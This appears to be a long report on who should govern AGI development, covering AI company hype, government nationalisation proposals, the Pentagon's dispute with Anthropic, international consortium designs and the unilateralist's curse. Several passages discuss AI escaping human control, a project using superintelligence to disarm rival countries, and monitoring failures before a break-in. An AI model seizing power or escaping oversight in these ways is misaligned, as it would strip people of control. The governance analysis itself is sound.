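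Barkett finds four rhetorical moves in both essays. First, the writers deny being prophets but go on to make prophecies. Amodei, for example, complains about AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then describes how AI could defeat most diseases and double the human lifespan. Second, the writers present AGI as the next step in human history, so that doing without it hardly seems possible. Third, they admit to risks but fit them into an optimistic story. Fourth, they make companies like their own seem essential to a good outcome without dwelling on the fact that these companies sell a product.

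Barkett accepts that the two essays are partly ordinary marketing, meant to please investors and calm regulators. If they only advertised existing businesses, rules about honest disclosure might be enough. But he thinks they also establish the role of steward of humanity's technological future, and present the head of an AI company as a natural person to fill it. The people whom both essays describe as the main beneficiaries, such as the sick and the poor in developing countries, have no part in deciding what that future should be.

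In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that promises about a distant and vaguely defined future attract investment because nobody can check them yet. In his view, these promises also make private companies look like the rightful guardians of that future.

A defender of the companies would answer that people can already check some of the promises. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 and would be able to prove unsolved mathematical theorems. Alpöge has since used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in 2025 that AGI was not technically feasible, a claim that now looks much less accurate than Amodei's forecast. The promises about disease and poverty remain unproven.

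The defender could add that people with no AI products to sell, including Hinton and the researchers at MIRI, also expect superintelligence and want governments to prohibit it. So someone can expect AGI without concluding that its development should be left to companies. The Statement on Superintelligence also has wide support, so the companies' stories haven't kept people from considering alternatives. Barkett's evidence comes from only two essays, and he says his method can't show whether readers were persuaded.

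These replies address the charge of hype better than the one about authority. Correctly predicting where there is oil doesn't give a geologist the right to drill for it. Amodei partly accepts this in his plan for pacing the frontier, which calls for laws and outside evaluators, but his company still helps to design the rules. The companies should be consulted because they know more about their models than anyone else, but that is a poor reason to let them decide how much everyone else should risk.

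## Should a national government take over AGI development?

An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how much risk the public should bear, because voters can remove it. Some AI executives agree, at least in theory. Altman has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But supporters of a government takeover disagree about how much of AGI development the government should control.

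Regulation lets companies own their models and choose what to build, within rules the state enforces. Part-ownership gives the state shares, which can bring it profits, votes or both. Compulsory contracts let the owners keep their company but require them to serve the government on its terms. A single state project goes furthest, because the government brings the leading researchers and their chips together and decides what they build.

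### The case for a single project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The Commission also wanted long federal contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, so it seems to have imagined a network of contractors more than a government laboratory.

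Aschenbrenner made a fuller case the same year in *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to decide wars, and he thinks no government would leave such a weapon to a start-up. He argues that a start-up can't stop Chinese spies from stealing its models, so an American lead is worth little until the government guards the work. He also trusts a military chain of command, overseen by Congress and the courts, more than a chief executive who answers to a company board. OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman and failed, which supports this last argument.

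Aschenbrenner expects companies to join a government AGI project more or less voluntarily, without the government having to seize anything, much as Lockheed Martin builds fighter jets for the Pentagon. But unlike a jet on the ground, an AI model can do damage while engineers are still testing it, so the government would have to supervise an AI contractor much more closely than it supervises Lockheed Martin.

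Hastings-Woodhouse describes a law the US government could use if AI companies refused to cooperate. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president control the distribution of essential goods and compel companies to accept defence contracts. By directing all advanced chips to one project, a president could prevent anyone else from training a frontier model, even if the government owned no shares in AI companies. Whether the Act allows this is disputed.

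Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralising is wise. Her paper asks how to make such a project less dangerous, and proposes seven safeguards:

1. Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing, and whenever a model shows an ability on a set list.
2. Both staff and leaders can trigger an emergency pause, and the project must show that each new stage is safe before starting it.
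3. A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, can block the training of new models.
4. Internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
5. A geopolitics division follows rivals' progress and plans for crises, including a power grab inside the project.
6. Another team develops ways to verify an international agreement.
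7. The board limits how much of the research AI systems may do by themselves.

For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Her proposed dissent channel would give anonymous critics a representative to argue for them until somebody resolved their complaint.

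A fast warning helps only if the person who receives it is willing to stop. The Commission wanted a project dedicated to racing, and the project's leaders would be under great pressure to overrule a cautious board. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give the board its authority by law, so that a president couldn't simply ignore it. That is better than a promise, but it assumes that Congress would defend the board during what everyone believed was a race with China.

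### One Western project or several?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson work at Forethought, a research group that studies how society might handle advanced AI. Their paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares having a single Western project with having several, looking at the effects on racing, security and power.

A single project would end racing between Western companies. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this usually improves safety. Hadshar and Davidson expect a smaller gain, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could reduce racing between separate companies. Rivalry also does some good, since companies look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to look responsible.

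A government takeover could lengthen or shorten America's lead over China. Suppose that American companies would reach AGI in 36 months and Chinese ones in 48. If pooling America's chips saved six months, the lead would grow from 12 months to 18, and the United States could use some of that time for safety. But if China responded by pooling its own chips and saved eight months, the lead would fall to ten. Hadshar and Davidson add that a central project might be slow and bureaucratic, or might provoke China into blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had set up a project to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause.

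A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would also be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising would probably do more to keep models from criminals and small states than from China, which has the most skill and the strongest motive to steal them. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. It was secret, military and well guarded, yet Soviet spies learned enough that the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

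Hadshar and Davidson worry mainly that a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct, and they have to sell their best models to keep up, which gives everyone else access to advanced AI. A single project would remove both protections and tie the only developer closely to the president. Its designers could let many companies sell access to its models, but the project could end that policy more easily than a company that depends on sales could stop selling. They haven't seen a convincing plan for making a centralised project obey its own checks once it had enormous power.

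They call the overall effect "very unclear", but their best guess is that centralising would be harmful. They think how well either arrangement is designed and run matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then pass its models to competing companies. Or several companies could continue developing AI but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

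Hadshar and Davidson assumed that governments could fairly easily regulate the worst effects of racing between Western companies, though they listed weak regulation among the ways they might be wrong. Events since 2024 have weakened that assumption. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI employees warned managers about inadequate monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in and were told that tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

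Hadshar and Davidson's verdict also depends on their view that AI is fairly unlikely to escape human control. Both put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose centralising would cut the chance of such a catastrophe by a tenth but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3% to 5%. If the chance of catastrophe started at 5%, centralising would lower it by only half a percentage point, less than the two points it would add to the chance of dictatorship. If it started at 50%, the reduction would be five points, which outweighs the added risk of dictatorship. Someone as worried about misalignment as Yudkowsky could therefore accept everything they say about power and still want a single project, provided it really was safer, which Hadshar and Davidson doubt.

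Some people think the argument is pointless because rising costs will leave only one project anyway. Hadshar and Davidson reply that costs alone don't require this. If AGI cost $100 billion to build and earned $250 billion in total, two companies could each build it, split the revenue and make a profit.

### Taking half the shares

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public a 50% stake in the country's largest AI companies. The companies would transfer the stock to a national fund as a one-time tax, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders argues that AI was built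 on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the earnings.

His office values the fund at $7 trillion and proposes an annual dividend of 5%, which is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. But Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise at least some of the money, and it would lose votes with every share it sold.

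Owning half the stock may not give the public control either. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so half of the ordinary voting shares would give the public only about a quarter of the votes, unless the tax also applied to the founders' special share.

The law professor Ilya Somin (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that the plan violates the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. Sanders calls the plan a tax, and Congress has broad powers to tax, so the courts would have to decide whether it is one.

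Some people who share Sanders's aims raise a different objection. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, warns that a government with shares in AI companies would want those shares to rise. It would be tempted to weaken regulations, suppress competitors and push people to use AI where it does no good. Sanders's own policies conflict in this way, because the permanent ban on superintelligence that he and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September would probably wipe out much of the fund's value.

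Full public ownership avoids that conflict because there is no share price to protect. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), from the same site, proposes that if the companies fail financially, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control.

The idea of public shares has support well beyond the left. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman pitched it to Trump in early 2025, and that Trump said in June 2026 that "pieces could be given to the American public". In the version officials discussed, companies would hand over shares voluntarily and households might receive dividends.

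David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, called this a step towards "corporate-government fusion". He fears a government AI that could rewrite history, watch everyone and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour. Adam Thierer makes a broader case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. Like Hayek, he thinks competition finds answers that no planner could, and he opposes both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" versions such as equity stakes.

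Thierer's best evidence is that the Trump administration has recently taken special stakes in about a dozen companies and used its stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. He expects officials with similar power over AI companies to influence what those companies' models tell people. His example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which protected airlines from competition until Congress abolished it, is weaker evidence about ownership because the Board regulated the airlines but didn't own them. The example counts equally against licensing privately owned AI companies.

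### Taking everything

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take over AI companies without paying for them. Readers of his first column thought he was proposing a bailout, partly because France paid enormous sums for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the issue is sovereignty. He thinks a handful of billionaires should not own AI if it is a weapon of mass destruction, as some of its makers suggest.

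Ackerman had described a method a year earlier in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. He expected the AI bubble to burst and the companies to ask for help in the name of national security. The government could then use the Defense Production Act to impose contracts at nearly confiscatory prices. He admitted the law was an obstacle. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the steel mills, and a year later Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman hoped that creative lawyers, or new judges, could find a way around these limits.

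Ackerman's argument from sovereignty has some force, because a company that compares its product to the atomic bomb can hardly insist that the product is a private matter. His method is harder to defend, because he wants democratic control but would get it by stretching a vague law that lets a president act largely alone. Trump was the first president to threaten a frontier AI company with that law, and his administration wanted fewer limits on military AI.

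### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms ruled out two military uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass spying on Americans. In January 2026 Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* reports that he threatened to cancel the contract, designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act.

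Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose the designation, which no American company had received before. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* points out that the threats contradicted each other. If Claude endangered national security, the Pentagon had no reason to force Anthropic to supply it.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation violated Anthropic's freedom of speech. The government had also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. The court called the evidence for all these measures "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

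On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably do so because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

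The government's side has a reasonable argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) says a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but the military can't plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This is a problem for anyone who wants developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, because that ability also makes them unreliable military suppliers.

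The dispute strengthens Hadshar and Davidson's worry about power, because no company could have refused in a single state project. But it also shows that one company's refusal achieves little when three others hold similar contracts. A phrase like "any lawful use" is alarming mainly where the law permits too much. If Americans don't want AI used for mass surveillance, Congress could prohibit it, and the law would bind both companies and a state project.

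### Regulation by promise or by law

For most other purposes, the US government has left the companies to regulate themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on September 29, 2026. They promised internal controls and independent audits. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

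The commitment is only "morally binding", which means that nobody can enforce it. Görgen explains that each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its word. The Speaker of the House promised "consequences" but didn't say what they would be. The commitment could still be useful if a later law made the audits compulsory, since the companies would already have auditors.

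Anthropic wants a fairly mild AI law. In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The government could block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that safety advocates considered this weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. They had reason to worry about who would check the models, because the bill wouldn't require evaluators to have a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic agreed to rewrite that wording.

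Ackerman attacks the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. He takes it to mean that Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to kill up to 50 people. This reading is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same figures.

A bigger weakness of Anthropic's draft is its requirement that a catastrophe be imminent. Suppose officials think a new model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within three years. Under the draft, they would probably lose in court, and the company could release the model. Under Sanders and Casar's bill of September 2026, the company would have to wait until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence approved it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti,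 2026) reports that the bill would also pause the most advanced development until safety rules existed, and that some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

Both bills leave the companies in private hands, and they differ mostly in who has to prove what. Requiring approval makes sense when the harm would be irreversible, but it would delay many harmless models, perhaps for years if the department is short of experts. Approval could also come too late to prevent harm, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. Sanders and Casar's bill has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

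### How different is China?

Private companies build most of China's leading AI models, though American arguments for a state project often treat China as if it already had one. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot raised money from investors, and Alibaba sells its shares abroad. According to the RAND Corporation's *Full Stack* (Chan et al., 2025), the Chinese state supports such companies with money, research laboratories and computing. Its national AI investment fund, set up in 2025, had about $8 billion, while Anthropic raised more than eleven times as much in its stock market listing.

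The Chinese government has the power to screen generative AI before its public release, which the American government lacks. Since 2023, companies have generally needed to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering generative AI to the Chinese public, and the models' answers must respect "core socialist values". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2025) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that these rules protect the public much less than they seem to. She thinks they mostly signal support for the industry, and that this leniency could lead to accidents.

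The Chinese and American systems have also become more alike. Chinese state bodies hold small stakes with special rights in parts of Alibaba and ByteDance, and the American government now holds special stakes in some companies, though not yet in a leading AI developer. The two systems differ more in how companies can respond to government pressure. Anthropic sued when the Pentagon punished it, and won in one of two courts. Alibaba accepted a $2.8 billion fine from China's competition regulator in 2021 and publicly thanked the government for its supervision.

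## Would an international project be better?

An American project would at best answer to Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity. Everyone else would have reason to worry if AGI gave its first owner power over other countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first AGI project might become a world government in practice, without anyone planning it.

Whoever runs the project decides what its AGI will do. If the AGI then improves itself into superintelligence very quickly, the project could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries before they could respond. It might later give power back, for instance by publishing the model's weights, but nobody could force it to.

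This argument assumes that developers have learned to control what AGI does, since otherwise the AI would hold the power. It also assumes that progress is very fast, lasts long enough and takes place mostly inside one project, without much help from outside suppliers, and that no other country stops the project in time. Forethought claims only that nobody can rule all this out. It thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government could seize it first.

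*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports doubts that superintelligence would let one country disarm another. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countries could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat, and others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. But even an unfounded fear of being disarmed could lead a country to attack first.

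Forethought concludes that it would be better for several democracies to run the first AGI project together, so that if one government became authoritarian, the others could resist it. It sees less need to include everyone, because moving from one ruler to 100 million citizens multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while expanding from there to all 8 billion multiplies it by only 80. This is an odd way to count, because it makes leaving out 7.9 billion people seem minor. Forethought also argues, more practically, that the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power to a global democracy.

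### Five designs

Hassabis's ideal was a CERN for AGI, in which scientists from many countries share a laboratory. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium with a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the United States and its allies. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) takes as its model Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite network. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would leave AGI development to companies and let foreigners buy shares in them.

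| Design | Members | Who decides | Who pays | What is centralised | Who may use the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AGI | Western allies, or all countries | At CERN, each country has one vote | Governments | One laboratory's research | CERN publishes its results |
| MAGIC | Any country that signs | Not specified | Member states | All advanced AI development | Members, once the product seems safe |
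| Allied partnership | The US and democratic allies | The US, after consulting the others | Governments, companies and investors | The largest training runs, in stages | People in member countries |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, and others who buy in | Countries, by size of shareholding | Shareholders | Frontier training | Members, and countries that agree not to compete |
| Open global investment | Investors worldwide | Shareholders, under the host government's rules | Investors | Nothing, or one favoured company | Customers, unless the host government forbids it |

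CERN works well partly because particle physicists need a machine that no single country wants to pay for, and because publishing their results endangers nobody. Neither is true of AGI. CERN also spends less than $2 billion a year, a small fraction of what Anthropic raised in its stock market listing. Bostrom doubts that governments would currently agree to a CERN for AGI that could gain a commanding lead. Unless they also banned its competitors, it would be one more laboratory racing to build AGI.

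MAGIC includes such a ban. Nobody else could train a model with more than about 10²⁴ operations, and cloud companies would have to block larger runs. MIRI later chose the same limit for its draft treaty. MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones, and would build more capable ones only after proving the earlier ones safe. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold.

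Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would ever agree to this, and they give no voting rule. *Taking control* (2023), which includes MAGIC in a larger package of policies, says it would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. Without a voting rule, nobody can tell whether that is true. If the first AGI project might end up governing the world, it is especially important to specify its constitution.

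Belfield is more definite about who would hold power. He expects the United States to reject any voting system that could produce gridlock or outvote it, so allies would get consultation and the right to leave. Their leaving could hurt the project, because the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American protection against China, which weakens any threat to leave. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for partners without votes, because Britain and Canada gave it scientists and research, and the United States denied them the bomb after the war.

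Bostrom relies on property law, which courts and investors already understand. If influential people in many countries owned shares in the leading developer, they would lose money when anyone seized or sabotaged it. He also argues that open investment would be less unequal than nationalisation. He estimates that world stock ownership has a Gini index of 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one person owns everything. A project that all Americans owned equally and nobody else owned would score 0.96.

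That comparison holds better for money than for power. Bostrom suggests several classes of share, for example Class A shares with one vote each and Class C shares with 1,000. If 1% of the shares were Class C and the rest Class A, the Class C holders would have 91% of the votes. He would like votes to be widely spread too, but Anthropic's listing let foreigners buy shares and left its founders able to outvote them. Most of the tax on an American developer's profits would also go to the United States, which Bostrom accepts is a reason for other countries to prefer a project like Intelsat.

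### Who could outvote whom

Governments founded Intelsat in 1964. Its members held votes roughly in proportion to their investment. The United States began with about 61% of the votes and lost its majority when permanent rules replaced the interim ones in 1973. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents this as evidence that countries can jointly build a technology with great commercial and strategic value.

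Forethought's version for AGI would have nine founding countries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models of their own. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to countries and companies, but companies would get no votes.

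Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Major ones, such as what goals to give the AI or when to release it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The table assumes that countries have bought all the shares on sale.

| Who votes in favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
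| The US and all eight other founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| The US and everyone except the other founders | 85% | Passes | Fails, with one founder of nine |
| Everyone except the US | 48% | Fails | Fails |

Nothing can pass if the United States opposes it. Other countries can only block major decisions, most easily if four of the eight smaller founders vote against them. If those eight hold equal shares, four of them, with 7.5% of the votes, could stop the release of a model. Countries outside the founding group cannot block these decisions. Even if China bought every share on sale and won over every country with part of the reserved 10%, the founders could still outvote it 67% to 33%, just above the two-thirds majority they need.

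The rules are weaker at the start. Before any country buys part of the 23%, the United States holds 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, if only voting shares count. That is enough for a major decision, so the founders' agreement would be the only check. But the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires only two-thirds of the votes, with no mention of the founders' agreement. As drafted, it would let the United States decide everything alone until others bought in, which any country thinking of joining should want fixed first.

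Votes would also mean little if the United States took over the data centres, half of which would be on its soil. Forethought therefore proposes that the leaders of every founding country have access to a switch that shuts the data centres down. It also proposes encrypting the models so that unlocking them would require the consent of six founders. It admits that the United States might refuse the switches. The encryption would protect a stored model better than one in use, because the project would have to unlock a model to run it.

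Members are meant to replace these arrangements with permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members did renegotiate, and the American share fell, but satellites had not given the United States the means to disarm its partners. If the world-government argument is right, AGI would make the largest shareholder far stronger in the second negotiation than in the first.

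### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

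Five days later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out how to enforce the ban. The Americans would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while only the Americans had bombs. On December 30 the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

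Baruch's insistence on limiting the veto gave the Soviet government an easy reason to refuse, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific the month after he spoke. But a better offer might also have failed, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and may have been unwilling to accept any plan that stopped it.

The same dispute over who goes first would arise with AI. Under Forethought's plan, China would stop training frontier models without permission while an American-led project continued. In return, China would get cheap access, some shares and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. Baruch at least offered to give up the American bombs eventually. MAGIC is fairer in this respect because every national project would stop, but the leading country would have to give up its lead.

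In some ways, a deal on AI would be easier than one on nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that escaped control would threaten its makers as well as their enemies. If both sides believe this, they have a reason to cooperate that Truman and Stalin lacked. The supply chain is also easier to police. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each item on the main list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

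Other differences make a deal harder. Soviet engineers needed years to turn stolen designs into a bomb, but a thief with a model's weights and enough chips could run it almost at once. The American government owned its bombs, while private investors own the leading AI models. China also has less reason to accept a junior role than the Soviet Union had, because its best models are only months behind America's.

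### Speed, theft and rivals

International projects are often slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that Hausenloy and colleagues cite as a precedent, counts the United States, China and Russia among its members. They signed the agreement in 2006, and the reactor isn't due to begin research until 2034. To reduce delay, Forethought would start with a few countries, hire existing AI companies and let the United States make most decisions. Bostrom would avoid the delay by using existing companies and adding treaties later. Slowness would be less of a problem for MAGIC, which aims to develop AI as safely as possible rather than as soon as possible, but it would be a serious one if competitors carried on at full speed.

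Theft is harder to deal with. Bostrom asks how a laboratory with staff from nearly 200 countries, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, could keep its models secret. Belfield would keep the computers in the United States and have American agencies guard them, though he acknowledges that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. Hausenloy and colleagues would let any country join the ban but admit only vetted researchers to the laboratory. Restricting access this way would probably work better, but countries with no researchers there would have to trust the countries that had some.

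The risk of theft is also Belfield's main reason for leaving out China. He thinks an allied project could still reassure China by sharing risk assessments and some details of planned training runs, and that involving several governments would make a surprise attack harder to prepare. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a Western monopoly meant to win such a race could provoke China into starting one by cutting off trade in AI with countries that refused its terms.

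A monopoly also has no competitor to expose its mistakes. Forethought lists concentrated power among its main reservations, but expects member governments to demand checks because each would fear the others. Such checks would protect members from one another more than they would protect everyone else. Bostrom prefers to keep the company and its government separate, so that each can resist the other. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a company can resist for a while but suffers considerably for it.

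Since first writing Forethought's proposal, its author has become more hesitant about it, because self-improvement may have smaller effects than expected and companies may have commercial reasons to solve alignment themselves. Either would weaken the case for a new institution on this scale.

### What governments were discussing at the end of 2026

The most prominent recent proposal, from Britain, is much more modest than any of these designs. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that President Trump had told the same meeting hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence.

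Burnham returned to the subject on November 30, after Britain's AI Security Institute had warned him that companies were using AI to build their next models. The institute called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

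1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers share what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The Compact would leave AI development with its current developers. The announcement includes no capability limits, penalties or plans for a joint laboratory, although the institute is to publish more detailed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The second and third guardrails resemble the outside evaluation that Amodei wants, so some companies might accept them readily. The first would be much harder to meet if governments took it literally, because nobody can yet guarantee it for the most capable models.

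Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is also putting this agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. That is a gamble, since a British law would need only Parliament's consent. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a report by *Politico*, described American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says the plan needs both the United States and China. A coalition without them could still set standards for what its members buy, but it would lack the two governments with the most power over frontier companies.

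## Does restricting access to powerful models reduce the danger?

The last of Burnham's four guardrails would keep AI away from bad actors. Developers already attempt this by restricting access, offering a model only to chosen users or only with safeguards that the developer controls. The opposite policy is to publish the weights. Restricting access can hinder attackers, but it also keeps the model from many people who would use it for defence, and it stops working once somebody else builds or steals a similar model.

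### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous release takes only one developer who thinks it is a good idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, worked out how fast this danger grows with the number of people who could act. Suppose that n developers each hold a model whose release would do more harm than good. Each wants only the common good and studies the question separately, but has a chance p of wrongly concluding that release would be beneficial. The chance that at least one of them releases the model is

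1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 40% with ten developers and 64% with twenty.

The decision in this example falls to the most optimistic developer, who is probably too optimistic, much as the winner of an auction has probably overpaid. This happens even though nobody is selfish or unusually careless. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't, and Austin did so because he thought they could do little harm.

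The chance that any one actor wrongly goes ahead, p, depends on how harmful the action is and how widely people's estimates of its value vary. Bostrom and colleagues treat each estimate as the true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time, and with four actors there is roughly a 50% chance that at least one does. If the true value is −3, the chance is only about 1% even with ten actors. The unilateralist's curse is therefore worst for actions that are only moderately harmful or whose effects are hard to estimate. Releasing a frontier model probably belongs in the second group, since forecasts of the danger from AI differ so widely.

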